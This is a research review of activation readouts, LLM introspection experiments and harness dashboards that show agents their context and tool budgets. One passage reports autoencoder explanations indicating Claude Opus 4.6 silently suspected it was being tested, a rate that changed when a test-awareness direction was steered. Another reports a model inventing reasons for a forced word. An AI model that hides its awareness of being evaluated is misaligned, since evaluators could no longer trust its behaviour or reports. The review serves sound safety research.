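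Reading one activation requires generating about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, and an agent's transcript can be far longer. Reading one activation per step is feasible, but returning every reading in full would add 100,000 tokens to the context over 200 steps. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

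The explanations also contain made-up claims. When explaining a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser cited a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

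### How much is already in the text?

A verbaliser that only restates an agent's transcript is useless for readback, however accurate it is, because the agent already has the transcript. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older methods against this standard. Patchscopes inserts an activation into another prompt without any training, and latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains a verbaliser on the activations of a whole input. The test questions were about simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the input. For comparison, the same model received the input text and the question, with no activations.

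| Share of correct answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Input text only | 64% | 68% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

The text alone matched or beat the better verbaliser. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the recovered text. These answers matched LIT's performance on most tasks. A verbaliser could therefore succeed on such tests by reconstructing the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

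To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers taught facts about invented people to a target model but not to the verbaliser. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, LIT named the right country for 72% of the people. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that stereotypes no longer helped, this fell to 3%. When both the people and their attributes were fantasy, both methods scored zero on all six attributes. The researchers then taught the fantasy facts only to the verbaliser. A faithful description of the target's activations should have contained none of those facts, but LIT gave them as answers 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute.

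These were small models and older methods, and the result doesn't hold for every verbaliser. For example, the oracle that found the secret word had never been taught that word's role. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the explanations produced by natural language autoencoders for statements that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. These appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. The rate rose when the researchers added a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it, even though the prompts stayed the same. The explanations therefore evidently respond to the activations and not only to the prompt. They change in the expected direction, but their accuracy is unknown because nobody can observe what the model really suspected.

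### Predicting what a change to the prompt will do

A stricter test of a reading is whether it helps someone predict behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system for running this test on a large scale. It collects odd behaviours from ordinary conversations and finds their causes by editing the prompts. For example, in 26 of 30 responses explaining a script, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a function called randomNum could return. When the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

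Karvonen and colleagues turned each result into a claim that a given edit changes how often a given behaviour occurs. They labelled a claim true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged 1,294 claims about Gemma. It read only the transcript in the baseline condition, and in the other conditions it could also make up to five calls to a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder.

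None of the tools helped. Access to a tool changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and the settings, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges and with a second model under study. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but the tools still did not help.

Opus 4.8 did use the readings. In the randomNum case, a reading that mentioned a random integer "between min and max" pointed it to the right cause. Other readings misled it, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The larger problem was that the tools described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both usually visible in the transcript, but rarely connected the two. The natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims.

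Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much natural language autoencoders had contributed to their best-known successes. They took four cases in which an autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, including the rigged calculator. They described each behaviour to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, both trained before the cases were published, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time, and usually far more often.

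The study is a limited guide to readback. The judge was a stronger model than the one under study, so it may have extracted more from the transcript than an agent would from its own. Most of the behaviours were simple, and the question was always about causes. In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues note that practical uses often concern the model's state instead, such as whether it knew that it was concealing something. They still think causal claims based on such tools should be treated as only suggestive.

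They also give a convincing explanation for why the same tools did well in earlier tests. Fine-tuning had planted something unusual in the model, such as a secret word, which showed up in the activations as a concept absent from the prompt. Some feature of the prompt itself usually causes everyday behaviour, so nothing stands out in the activations.

### Right topic, wrong detail

Denamganaï's October 2026 study measured how precise the explanations are. He used a public natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and took one activation from near the end of each of 40 conversations. The autoencoder's own reconstructor served as the judge. It turned each candidate explanation back into an activation and scored how close the result was to the real one. This should favour the autoencoder, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbaliser and its scores are based on the true activation.

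The first task, identification, was to tell an activation's own explanation from explanations of other conversations. The correct explanation won all 320 comparisons. The second task, discrimination, was to tell the original explanation from versions in which another model had made a single claim false, for instance by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2% of the time, over 35 conversations. The 95% interval, 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected by chance.

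The gap arises because changing one word moved the reconstruction by only about 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the true activation. The effect of a single false detail is small compared with that error, so training barely penalizes it. Denamganaï cites a starker example from Zhang and Turner, who started one autoencoder on deliberately implausible explanations. After training, it recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal autoencoder, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible according to a language model judge, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

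Denamganaï's result comes from one small model and few conversations. He also assumed that the verbaliser's original explanation was true. Since these explanations contain some made-up claims, some comparisons were probably between two false claims, which would pull the score towards 50%. He tested only claims about the conversation, so the precision of claims about plans or intentions remains unknown. Still, the result is consistent with what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found on much larger models, that themes were more trustworthy than specifics.

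### Which readings are worth returning to a model

No readout of activations is accurate enough to replace facts that the harness or the transcript already contains, such as file names, numbers, error messages and token counts. A natural language autoencoder is particularly unsuited to supplying these facts, because a wrong file name would score almost as well on its training objective as the right one. Given the CHIVE result, an agent also shouldn't treat any of these tools' outputs as an explanation of why it made a mistake.

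A probe is the best candidate for a yes-or-no property that someone can label in advance. It takes little enough compute to run at every token, its error rate can be measured before deployment, and it outputs only a score, so it cannot produce a made-up explanation. Its accuracy depends entirely on the property, and the same is true of probes for reasoning errors. The AUROC of up to 0.83 for detecting passing code is high enough to prompt an extra test run but not to justify an edit. The 0.614 that Kumaran and colleagues obtained for predicting successful revisions is hardly worth reporting to the model.

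The Jacobian lens has the strongest evidence that what it reads affects the model's computation, so it is well suited to showing which concepts the model is using, such as an intermediate result or a suspicion about a web page. Since the model already uses these concepts, the most promising words to return are those that the lens finds in the activations but that don't appear in the transcript. A harness could filter for these automatically. It could also monitor a short list of words that signal errors and conflicts, using about as much compute as a few probes, but it would first need to measure how often those words appear when nothing is wrong.

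Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders make sense only at occasional decision points and for broad content. For example, they could be used to tell an agent that the model seems to doubt a tool's result, but not which digit of the result it doubts. An agent that receives such a reading should treat it as a reason to recheck the evidence it already has.

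## What models can already report about themselves without an added channel

How much a readout can add depends on what a model can already report and use unaided. Checking a model's reports requires separate evidence of its internal state, so researchers either plant a known state in the activations and ask the model about it, or compare the model's reports with a probe's reading of a state that arose without intervention.

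### Planting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey planted concepts using a method called concept injection. He made a vector for each of 50 words by recording a Claude model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. He then added one of these vectors to the activations at a single layer while the model read and answered a question. This is a form of steering, or changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

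Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting the injection and naming the word on about 20% of trials. No production model claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, because a model steered towards bread soon writes about bread and could infer the injection from its own text. As a control, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often.

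The 20% applies to the best layer (about two-thirds of the way through the network), the best injection strength, and a prompt that told the model what to look for. When the prompt asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 responses from Opus 4.1 suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Anthropic's newer, much stronger models may not score higher, because Lindsey found no strong link between capability and performance among the other models he tested.

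### Detecting a change without knowing what changed

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 words on two large open-weight models.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right word, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

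The percentages leave out garbled and off-topic responses. Qwen had only 30 control trials, so its true false-alarm rate could be almost 10%, which would be far too high for an agent that checked itself at every step.

Most of the correct names seem to be a side effect of the injection. When Qwen claimed a detection but named a wrong word, the word was "apple" 74.8% of the time. When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt instead of continuing through the answer, Qwen detected it about as often, but it mentioned the right word much less often for injections in the middle and later layers. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones, after about 43 words rather than 12 for injections at layer 35. The most likely explanation is that the model detects a disturbance early without identifying its content, and the continuing injection then pushes the right word into the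 answer.

Some of the detections are doubtful too. At many layers, Qwen answered yes just as often when asked whether another model had received an injection. At layer 30 it answered yes more often about itself, but a strong injection there also led it to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a real effect remains at such layers, because Qwen reported an injection more often than it made any of these false claims.

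*Introspection or entropy?*, a study of 14 open-weight models, proposes a simpler explanation, that an injection may just make a model less sure of its answer. The study compared the models' scores for "yes" and "no", because counting answers can miss a shift too small to turn a firm no into a yes. Averaged over all the models, injections moved answers to "Is the Earth flat?" towards yes about as far as they moved answers to the question about injected thoughts. They often moved answers to questions with an obvious yes, such as whether the Earth is round, towards no. When the question named a particular word, the models were no more likely to say yes if the injected word matched it. But the averages conceal large differences between models, in both directions, which the explanation does not account for.

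A test that doesn't ask a yes-or-no question avoids the bias towards yes. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found the same bias in Llama 3.1 8B, but the model could also identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. This worked only for injections in early layers. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters had to identify which of ten positions in the text had received the injection. All three beat the 10% expected from guessing. Random vectors of the same size did not produce the effect, and neither did writing the concept word into the text at that position. A bias towards yes cannot explain these results, so even small models have some access to disturbances in their activations.

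### How detection works, and why models often fail to report it

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects disturbances injected into its activations. A group of features in the later layers, which they call gates, pushes the model towards answering no by default. Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers each respond weakly to disturbances in particular directions, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the strongest gates to their no-injection values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Resetting the features that most promoted a yes made no real difference, which is evidence against the idea that injections simply push the model towards yes.

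Gemma acquires this mechanism late in its training. The base model, which has only learned to continue text, reported an injection in about 42% of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another model family, the ability appeared during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Other parts of the same training seem to suppress the ability. Models learn to decline some requests and perhaps also to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

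A better prompt can have a similar effect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) altered only the stored activations for an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, then asked the model whether a concept had been injected. Qwen answered yes 0.3% of the time. This rose to 39.9%, with 0.8% false alarms, when the prompt included a document on how a model might access such information. The logit lens showed signs of detection in the middle layers even when the written answer was no. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same pattern in the larger models they tested. In trials where the model denied an injection, the ratio of yes to no in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than normal. A lens could return such a signal to the model, but the document is the first thing to try because it doesn't require access to the activations.

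### Is this introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that models detect something, but doubt that the models are inspecting their own states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, they added a condition in which they tampered with the prompt instead of the activations. A model that monitors its own state should report only tampering with the activations, while one that reacts to anything odd should report both. Three open-weight models could not reliably tell the two kinds of tampering apart. The researchers could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models because nobody outside Anthropic can access their activations.

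Lindsey injected a word's vector over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. Every Claude model he tested did both well above chance, so these models can keep an injected concept separate from the text when asked about each. He notes that this is not very surprising, because middle layers are known to hold representations more abstract than the raw text.

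The circuit in Gemma looks like a stronger reply because it is a specific mechanism that detects disturbances, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that it may still be an ordinary anomaly detector. On this view, introspection requires a second-order process, a computation about another computation in the same system, and no experiment has yet demonstrated one. Reading its own activations is not enough to make a model introspective, since it also does that when it labels a film review as positive.

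The disagreement is partly about whether to use the word "introspection". Lederman and Mahowald describe much the same ability, detecting that something is wrong without knowing what, but call it introspection because an influential theory of human introspection has the same structure. Under either name, an agent with this ability might detect a problem but could not tell whether it was in its input or in its own processing, which require different remedies.

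### Rating a state that arose by itself

Unlike an injected concept, a natural state usually has a counterpart in the text, so a model may be able to report it from the text alone. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which a model sees sentences with labels computed from its own activations and then labels a new sentence. A simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers changed the labels so that the meaning of the text no longer helped, the models performed closer to chance.

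Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, studied states that arose naturally in 40 ten-turn conversations on everyday subjects such as meal planning. After each turn, they asked the model to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsiveness from 0 to 9. They compared this rating with a probe's reading of the model's previous reply, taken before the model saw the question. The probes were directions that separated replies written under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad.

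The ratings that Llama 3.2 3B wrote were nearly useless because it repeated the same few numbers, using on average between 1.1 and 3.9 different values depending on the state. The probabilities it assigned to each digit were more informative. When the researchers multiplied each digit by its probability and added up the results, the rank correlations between these averaged ratings and the probes' readings ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's reading explained up to about 93% of the variance in the ratings.

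The researchers also steered the model along each probe's direction while replaying the same conversations, and the ratings changed as expected. So the ratings depend on the activations, not only on the text. But steering towards happiness might raise the rating directly, much as steering towards bread makes a model write about bread. Lindsey's criteria for introspection exclude this case because they require the model to register its own state before describing it.

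The transcript contains only the digit, not the informative average, and for an agent this matters more than the size of the result. To give the agent the average, software would have to compute it from the token probabilities and write it into the prompt. That would itself be a readback channel, though one that needs no probe.

### Confidence and the detection of errors

Knowing its confidence is more useful to a coding agent than knowing its happiness. The trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, in which Gemma 3 27B missed most of its own errors, is a good measure of how much an unaided model can do with its confidence. Gemma rejected only 2% of its right answers, and since about a quarter of all its answers were wrong, roughly five in six rejections were correct. Gemma almost always changed the wrong answers it rejected, and about a third of those changes produced the right answer.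 Accuracy over all questions rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

When asked to check its trivia answers, Gemma flags 32% of its errors and 2% of its correct answers. It misses most errors, but the false-alarm rate is low enough that the model can safely act on the flags. The best coding probe from Silva and colleagues would detect only about 24% of errors at the same false-alarm rate, assuming its scores are normally distributed. The comparison is rough because predicting test results is much harder than checking trivia. Still, an added probe has to improve on simply asking the model to check.

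Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the confidence signal that their probes found. They replaced the input for the answer's tokens with averages, which almost eliminated the model's ability to detect errors, and then restored the original activations one location at a time. Restoring those at the line break just after the answer, at a middle layer, recovered about 74% of that ability. Restoring those at slightly later positions recovered none of it, so the model apparently does not use the signal at those positions, although probes could read it there.

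The most promising gap is in predicting which errors the model can fix. Probes did this only weakly on Gemma's trivia answers. They reached an AUROC of 0.774 for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.568 for the visible signals, and 0.862 when Gemma had to judge how two sentences were logically related, where the visible signals were at chance. An agent could use such a readout, but not its stated confidence, to decide whether to try again or look for help. However, the direction that worked on one task did not work on the other, so each task might need its own probe.

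### Recovering from a push off topic

In all these experiments, researchers ask the model about itself. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, looked instead for unprompted self-monitoring. They asked five models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them towards an unrelated feature at every generated token. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was explaining how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation, with a stray reference to the optics of refraction.

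Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted in 7.4% of responses, and the restart improved the answer in about half of those, or 3.8% of the total. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, stayed below 1%. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 responses. The count excludes responses that returned to the subject without an explicit restart, so it probably understates how often models recover.

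Llama 3.3 70B recovered much more often when the prompt told it to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. Restarts rose to 31.7% and successful restarts to 14.8%. The gain came from more attempts, since the share that succeeded hardly changed.

A control experiment suggests that the model restarts mostly because it reads what it has written, even though the restarts look like introspection. McKenzie and colleagues pasted the beginnings of steered, off-topic answers into a copy of the model that was running without steering. The copy restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model, and about 95% of the copy's restarts succeeded. The copy's activations contained no injected direction to detect, so the off-topic text was enough to trigger the restarts.

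The model's improvement after the restart is harder to explain, because the steering continues. On a separate 100-point scale for relevance, the continuation averaged 8.7 when the steered model began from nothing, 30.4 when it continued from an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 when it continued after its own correction. On-topic text accounts for only about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, or some internal mechanism may contribute. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features did not reduce them.

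Lindsey has more direct evidence that a model consults its earlier activations. He forced Opus 4.1 to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it called the word an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the forced word, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the forced word did not have this effect. The model evidently compares its output with a stored trace of what it was about to output, and relies on that trace even when it is false.

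### What is left for a channel to add

Judging whether an answer is doubtful is the most useful and best supported of these abilities, though Gemma still misses two errors in three. Models' reports of what their internal state contains are much less reliable, and the numerical self-ratings they write out are nearly useless. Models can also get facts about the run itself wrong, as when agents misjudged the size of their own context. Nearly all of this evidence comes from single questions and short conversations, so it is unknown how well these abilities hold up over a few hundred dependent steps.

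That leaves an activation readout mainly with signals that the model does not express, such as Gemma's internal signal of which errors it can fix. An experiment on such a readout also needs a comparison agent that receives only an instruction to check its work or watch for drift. One such sentence quadrupled Llama's restarts, so without this comparison, an effect of the reminder to check could be mistaken for an effect of the readout's content.

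## Experiments that show agents their context and budget

The largest gains on long tasks so far have come from showing agents how full the prompt is, how large and old each item in it is, and how many tokens or tool calls remain. None of this involves reading the model's activations. The figures are exact, so the open question is whether agents work better when they see them.

### How VISTA works

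Xu and colleagues' system, VISTA, sits between an unmodified model and its tools. It divides the transcript into blocks, typically a message or a tool result, and gives each block an identifier. After every tool result, it adds an updated dashboard to the prompt. The dashboard has a bar for the remaining budget and a row for each block, with the block's approximate size in tokens, its age in turns, its type, and whether it is visible, pinned or archived. It contains nothing about the task. In one set of runs on research questions, the dashboard's typical size peaked at about 340 tokens.

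The agent archives blocks by selecting them and writing a short summary. VISTA then moves the exact text to a file and leaves only the summary and the file's location in the prompt. The agent can later open the file like any other and read only selected lines. The agent can also bundle several archives into a larger one. A separate tool deletes blocks permanently.

If the next prompt would exceed the budget, VISTA enters overflow mode, which disables the ordinary task tools and lets the agent only archive or delete content until the prompt fits. VISTA also automatically moves some large tool results to files when the prompt is nearly full. If a new result still does not fit, VISTA rejects it and returns a message advising the agent to clear space or make a narrower request.

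In one run, the agent had to sort a mailbox. The dashboard listed an export of the inbox as the largest block, so the agent archived it to a file and continued with a much shorter prompt. Before its final action, it opened the file and read back the exact text, which it could not have done if it had replaced the export with a summary.

### Testing whether agents know how full their context is

Xu and colleagues also tested the premise that agents cannot judge these quantities for themselves. They cut off each of 29 real runs just before the agent first archived something, removed every trace of the dashboard, and asked four models about the remaining transcripts, which were up to 100,000 tokens long.

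| Median error | Total size | Size of one block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 37% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 24% |

With the dashboard in the prompt, the median error for total size fell to zero for all four models, and the error for single blocks fell to 2% or less. These drops are unsurprising, since the models only had to read a number from a table.

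The errors without the dashboard are more informative, because an agent that misjudges its total by almost half cannot plan around a limit. The models still had some sense of relative size. When they compared two blocks that differed by less than a factor of two, they picked the larger one 67–75% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

### What the dashboard added

The main test used LOCA-Bench, a set of office tasks such as collecting exam dates from a course website and a mailbox into a spreadsheet. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) starts from 15 tasks and uses software to vary how much material the accounts contain. The instructions stay the same while the amount an agent has to read grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each task has five versions at each length, and a script checks the final state of the files and accounts. Length alone makes these tasks much harder. Claude Opus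 4.5 solved 96% at 8,000 tokens and 15% at 256,000.

Xu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on the 75 tasks at 128,000 tokens, with a context budget of the same size. They also ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 165 general-assistant questions from GAIA. The baseline is a plain agent that keeps adding to its prompt and loses old material once the prompt is full.

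| Share solved | LOCA-Bench | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 22.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| VISTA without the dashboard | 37.3% | 50.0% | 68.5% |
| VISTA without recovery | 45.3% | 43.3% | 72.1% |
| VISTA | 50.7% | 58.0% | 73.3% |
| Automatic archiving, no dashboard | 44.0% | 45.3% | 63.6% |

The agent without the dashboard still had the tools for archiving and recovery, so the difference between its score and full VISTA's is the effect of the dashboard. The dashboard added 13 points on LOCA-Bench, 8 on BrowseComp-Plus and 5 on GAIA, in each case a little under half of VISTA's total gain over the plain agent. On LOCA-Bench, the full system solved 38 tasks, the variant without the dashboard solved 28, and a variant with the dashboard but no archiving solved 27. The agent evidently needs both the information and a way to act on it.

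On LOCA-Bench, full VISTA outperformed the plain agent, which had no dashboard, while using fewer tokens per task (2.86 million compared with 5.25 million). At Google's prices, full VISTA cost $0.93 per task and the plain agent $1.26.

VISTA's advantage depends on how much the agent has to read. At 8,000 tokens, VISTA solved 86.7% of the LOCA-Bench tasks and the plain agent solved 84.0%, a difference of two tasks. The gap reached 21 percentage points at 96,000 tokens and 28 at 128,000, then narrowed to 20 at 256,000, where both did badly. These results compare the whole system with the plain agent, so they do not show how the dashboard's own contribution changes with length.

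The BrowseComp-Plus setting also favoured VISTA. Xu and colleagues limited each prompt to 12,000 tokens, but the document with the answer typically turned up only after about 17,000 tokens of searching. The plain agent had often lost early evidence by the time it wrote its answer. With much larger windows, it could keep that evidence, and VISTA's lead shrank.

VISTA helped all four models from the size test on LOCA-Bench, though it helped GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro least. Xu and colleagues suggest that the interface can only bring out a skill that the model already has. They also compared showing the state with training, using Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. On BrowseComp-Plus, VISTA without training raised the model's score from 13.3% to 20.0%. Reinforcement learning on similar questions raised it to 27.3% with a more conventional method and to 31.3% with VISTA's interface. When the training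 questions came from GAIA instead, the same two methods reached only 17.3% and 21.3%, so on tasks unlike those used in training, showing the state worked about as well as training did.

*ContextBudget* (2026) shows search agents their context budget and trains them to decide when and how much to compress their history, and what to keep. The training gradually tightens the budget and penalises agents that exceed it.

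### A theorem about making room

In the simplified problem behind Xu and colleagues' theorem, a prompt of n blocks exceeds its limit. One block is κ times as large as each of the others, and archiving it would free exactly enough space. The agent will never need that block again, but it will need every other block later. If it cannot tell which block is large, it has to archive small ones until it happens to pick the large one or has freed enough space without it. It must later restore every small block it archived.

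Let Z be the number of small blocks the agent archives, and let I be the number of bits of information it has about which block is large. Then the average value of Z satisfies

E[Z] ≥ κ (1 − (I + 1)/ν), where ν = log₂((n − κ)/κ)

If a transcript has 60 blocks and one is four times the size of each of the others, an agent that chooses at random archives 3.8 small blocks on average, close to the maximum of four. To reduce that average to one, the agent needs at least 1.9 bits of information about which block is large. A list of block sizes provides the full 5.9 bits needed to identify the large block, so the agent archives no small ones. The information needed grows with the logarithm of the number of blocks, so a rough impression of size becomes less adequate as the transcript gets longer.

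The theorem predicts that an agent that cannot see sizes will archive too much, and the behaviour on LOCA-Bench partly matches this. Over the 75 tasks, the agent without the dashboard archived 255 times and recovered archived text 57 times. With the dashboard, it archived 69 times and recovered text 105 times.

The low number of recoveries needs a further explanation, because an agent that archives more useful blocks should have to bring more of them back. It may have gone without them and failed the task. It may also have fetched the same material again from the original source, which would help explain its high token use. Or it may have lost track of what it had archived, since the dashboard also serves as an index of the archives. In that case, some of the benefit came from the index, not from the sizes.

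The theorem also assumes that the largest block is the useless one. In a real task that block may matter most, and an agent can read its blocks and judge their relevance. Real agents can also estimate block sizes, and their typical error of 24–37% on a single block is often small enough for them to recognise a block four times as large as its neighbours. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect some benefit from a ledger, but it cannot explain a gain of 13 points.

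### How firm is the result?

On LOCA-Bench, agents completed 38 of 75 tasks with the dashboard and 28 without it, with one run per task. If the dashboard made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. The true uncertainty is greater, because the 75 tasks are five versions each of 15 tasks. The gaps on BrowseComp-Plus (87 against 75 questions) and GAIA (121 against 113) are also too small to be convincing individually. But all three results favor the dashboard, and when they are pooled, an overall difference this large would occur about one time in forty if the dashboard had no effect. The dashboard probably helps, though the size of the effect is poorly known.

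It is also unclear how the dashboard helps. The full VISTA agent archived something in only 29 of its 75 LOCA-Bench runs, so in the other 46 the dashboard cannot have helped by guiding what to archive. It may have made the agent more careful about how much it read. Xu and colleagues reworded the archiving instructions and redrew the dashboard as a status board, and neither change made much difference. They did not test a dashboard with false or shuffled figures, one of the controls a fair test needs. Part of the gain might therefore have come from regularly reminding the agent to tidy the prompt, even if the figures were wrong.

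The automatic rule in the last row of the table archives text without consulting the agent and shows it no dashboard, yet it solved 33 LOCA-Bench tasks, five more than the agent that managed its own context blind and only five fewer than full VISTA. So a harness that tracks the size of every block can sometimes use that information itself, without showing it to the agent. On the other two benchmarks, however, the rule did worse than even the agent without the dashboard. A fixed rule can't take into account which evidence will matter later, and that seems to be where an informed agent has an advantage.

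Comparisons with complete products are harder to interpret. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 42.7% on LOCA-Bench with the same model, but 22 of its 75 runs ended in technical errors that counted as failures. The 30-minute time limit also hurt VISTA, which reached it in 20 runs. On GAIA, Claude Code scored 73.9%, slightly higher than VISTA.

### Telling an agent only how much room is left

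VISTA combines a readout with new tools. Zeng and colleagues ran a simpler experiment on the same 75 tasks at 128,000 tokens. The software showed the agent its remaining context after each tool call and changed nothing else.

| | Context window | Without the figure | With the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 21.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 38.7% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 10.7% | 4.0% |

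The effect ranged from nine more tasks solved to five fewer, and each difference could be due to chance. Even if Gemini's gain is real, it cannot have come from better use of scarce space, because its runs without the figure averaged about 100,000 tokens, a tenth of its context window.

A more likely explanation is that it kept reading because it could see the figure. Zeng and colleagues found that agents become "impatient" as their context fills. In one task, an agent had to find every product that met certain criteria in a shop with more than 200 products. It fetched the first 100, found no match, and stopped. An agent that can see it has used only a tenth of its space has less reason to stop early, and Gemini's runs were about 40% longer when it had the figure. GPT-5.2's runs became more than four times as long, but it completed only two more tasks.

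DeepSeek showed the opposite effect, with shorter runs and fewer tasks solved. Its context window was barely larger than the material it had to read, so the figure would soon have shown that little room was left. This explanation is only plausible, because the three models differ in many other ways, but it suggests that the same kind of readout can lead an agent to work longer when it has plenty of room and stop sooner when it has little.

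### Budgets for tool calls

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) gave agents a different figure, the number of tool calls they had left. The study mainly used agents that answer hard research questions by searching the web and opening pages. Its Budget Tracker adds a line after each tool result with the number of searches and page visits used and remaining.

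Liu and colleagues found that agents given a larger budget left most of the extra unused. When they raised the limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30 calls per tool to 100, its average number of searches rose only from 13.8 to 14.2. It stopped when it had found a plausible answer or judged that it was stuck, and it had no information that there was budget left to search further. A reminder that some budget remained, sent whenever the agent proposed an answer, helped at first, but accuracy levelled off sooner than it did with the tracker.

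| Task and model | Limit on calls | Without tracker | With tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

On web research, the tracker slightly raised average accuracy for all three models that Liu and colleagues tried, on each of three sets of questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well with the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool as it did without the tracker at a limit of 100, and each question cost 31% less. At an equal limit, though, the agent with the tracker opened nearly twice as many pages, and the cost per question rose from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. Some of its advantage at a given limit therefore came from using more of its allowance.

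The software result is the strongest evidence that any figure from the harness improves an agent's work. It covers 500 tasks, so chance cannot explain the gain of 18.6 points, and the two agents made almost the same number of calls. The agent without the tracker averaged 46 calls against a limit of 50, so many of its runs must have reached the limit, presumably with the repair unfinished. An agent that can see it is near the limit can submit what it has. At a limit of 70, fewer runs would have been cut off, and the gain fell to 7 points. These results fit the theoretical case for ledgers, which supply facts that the transcript lacks.

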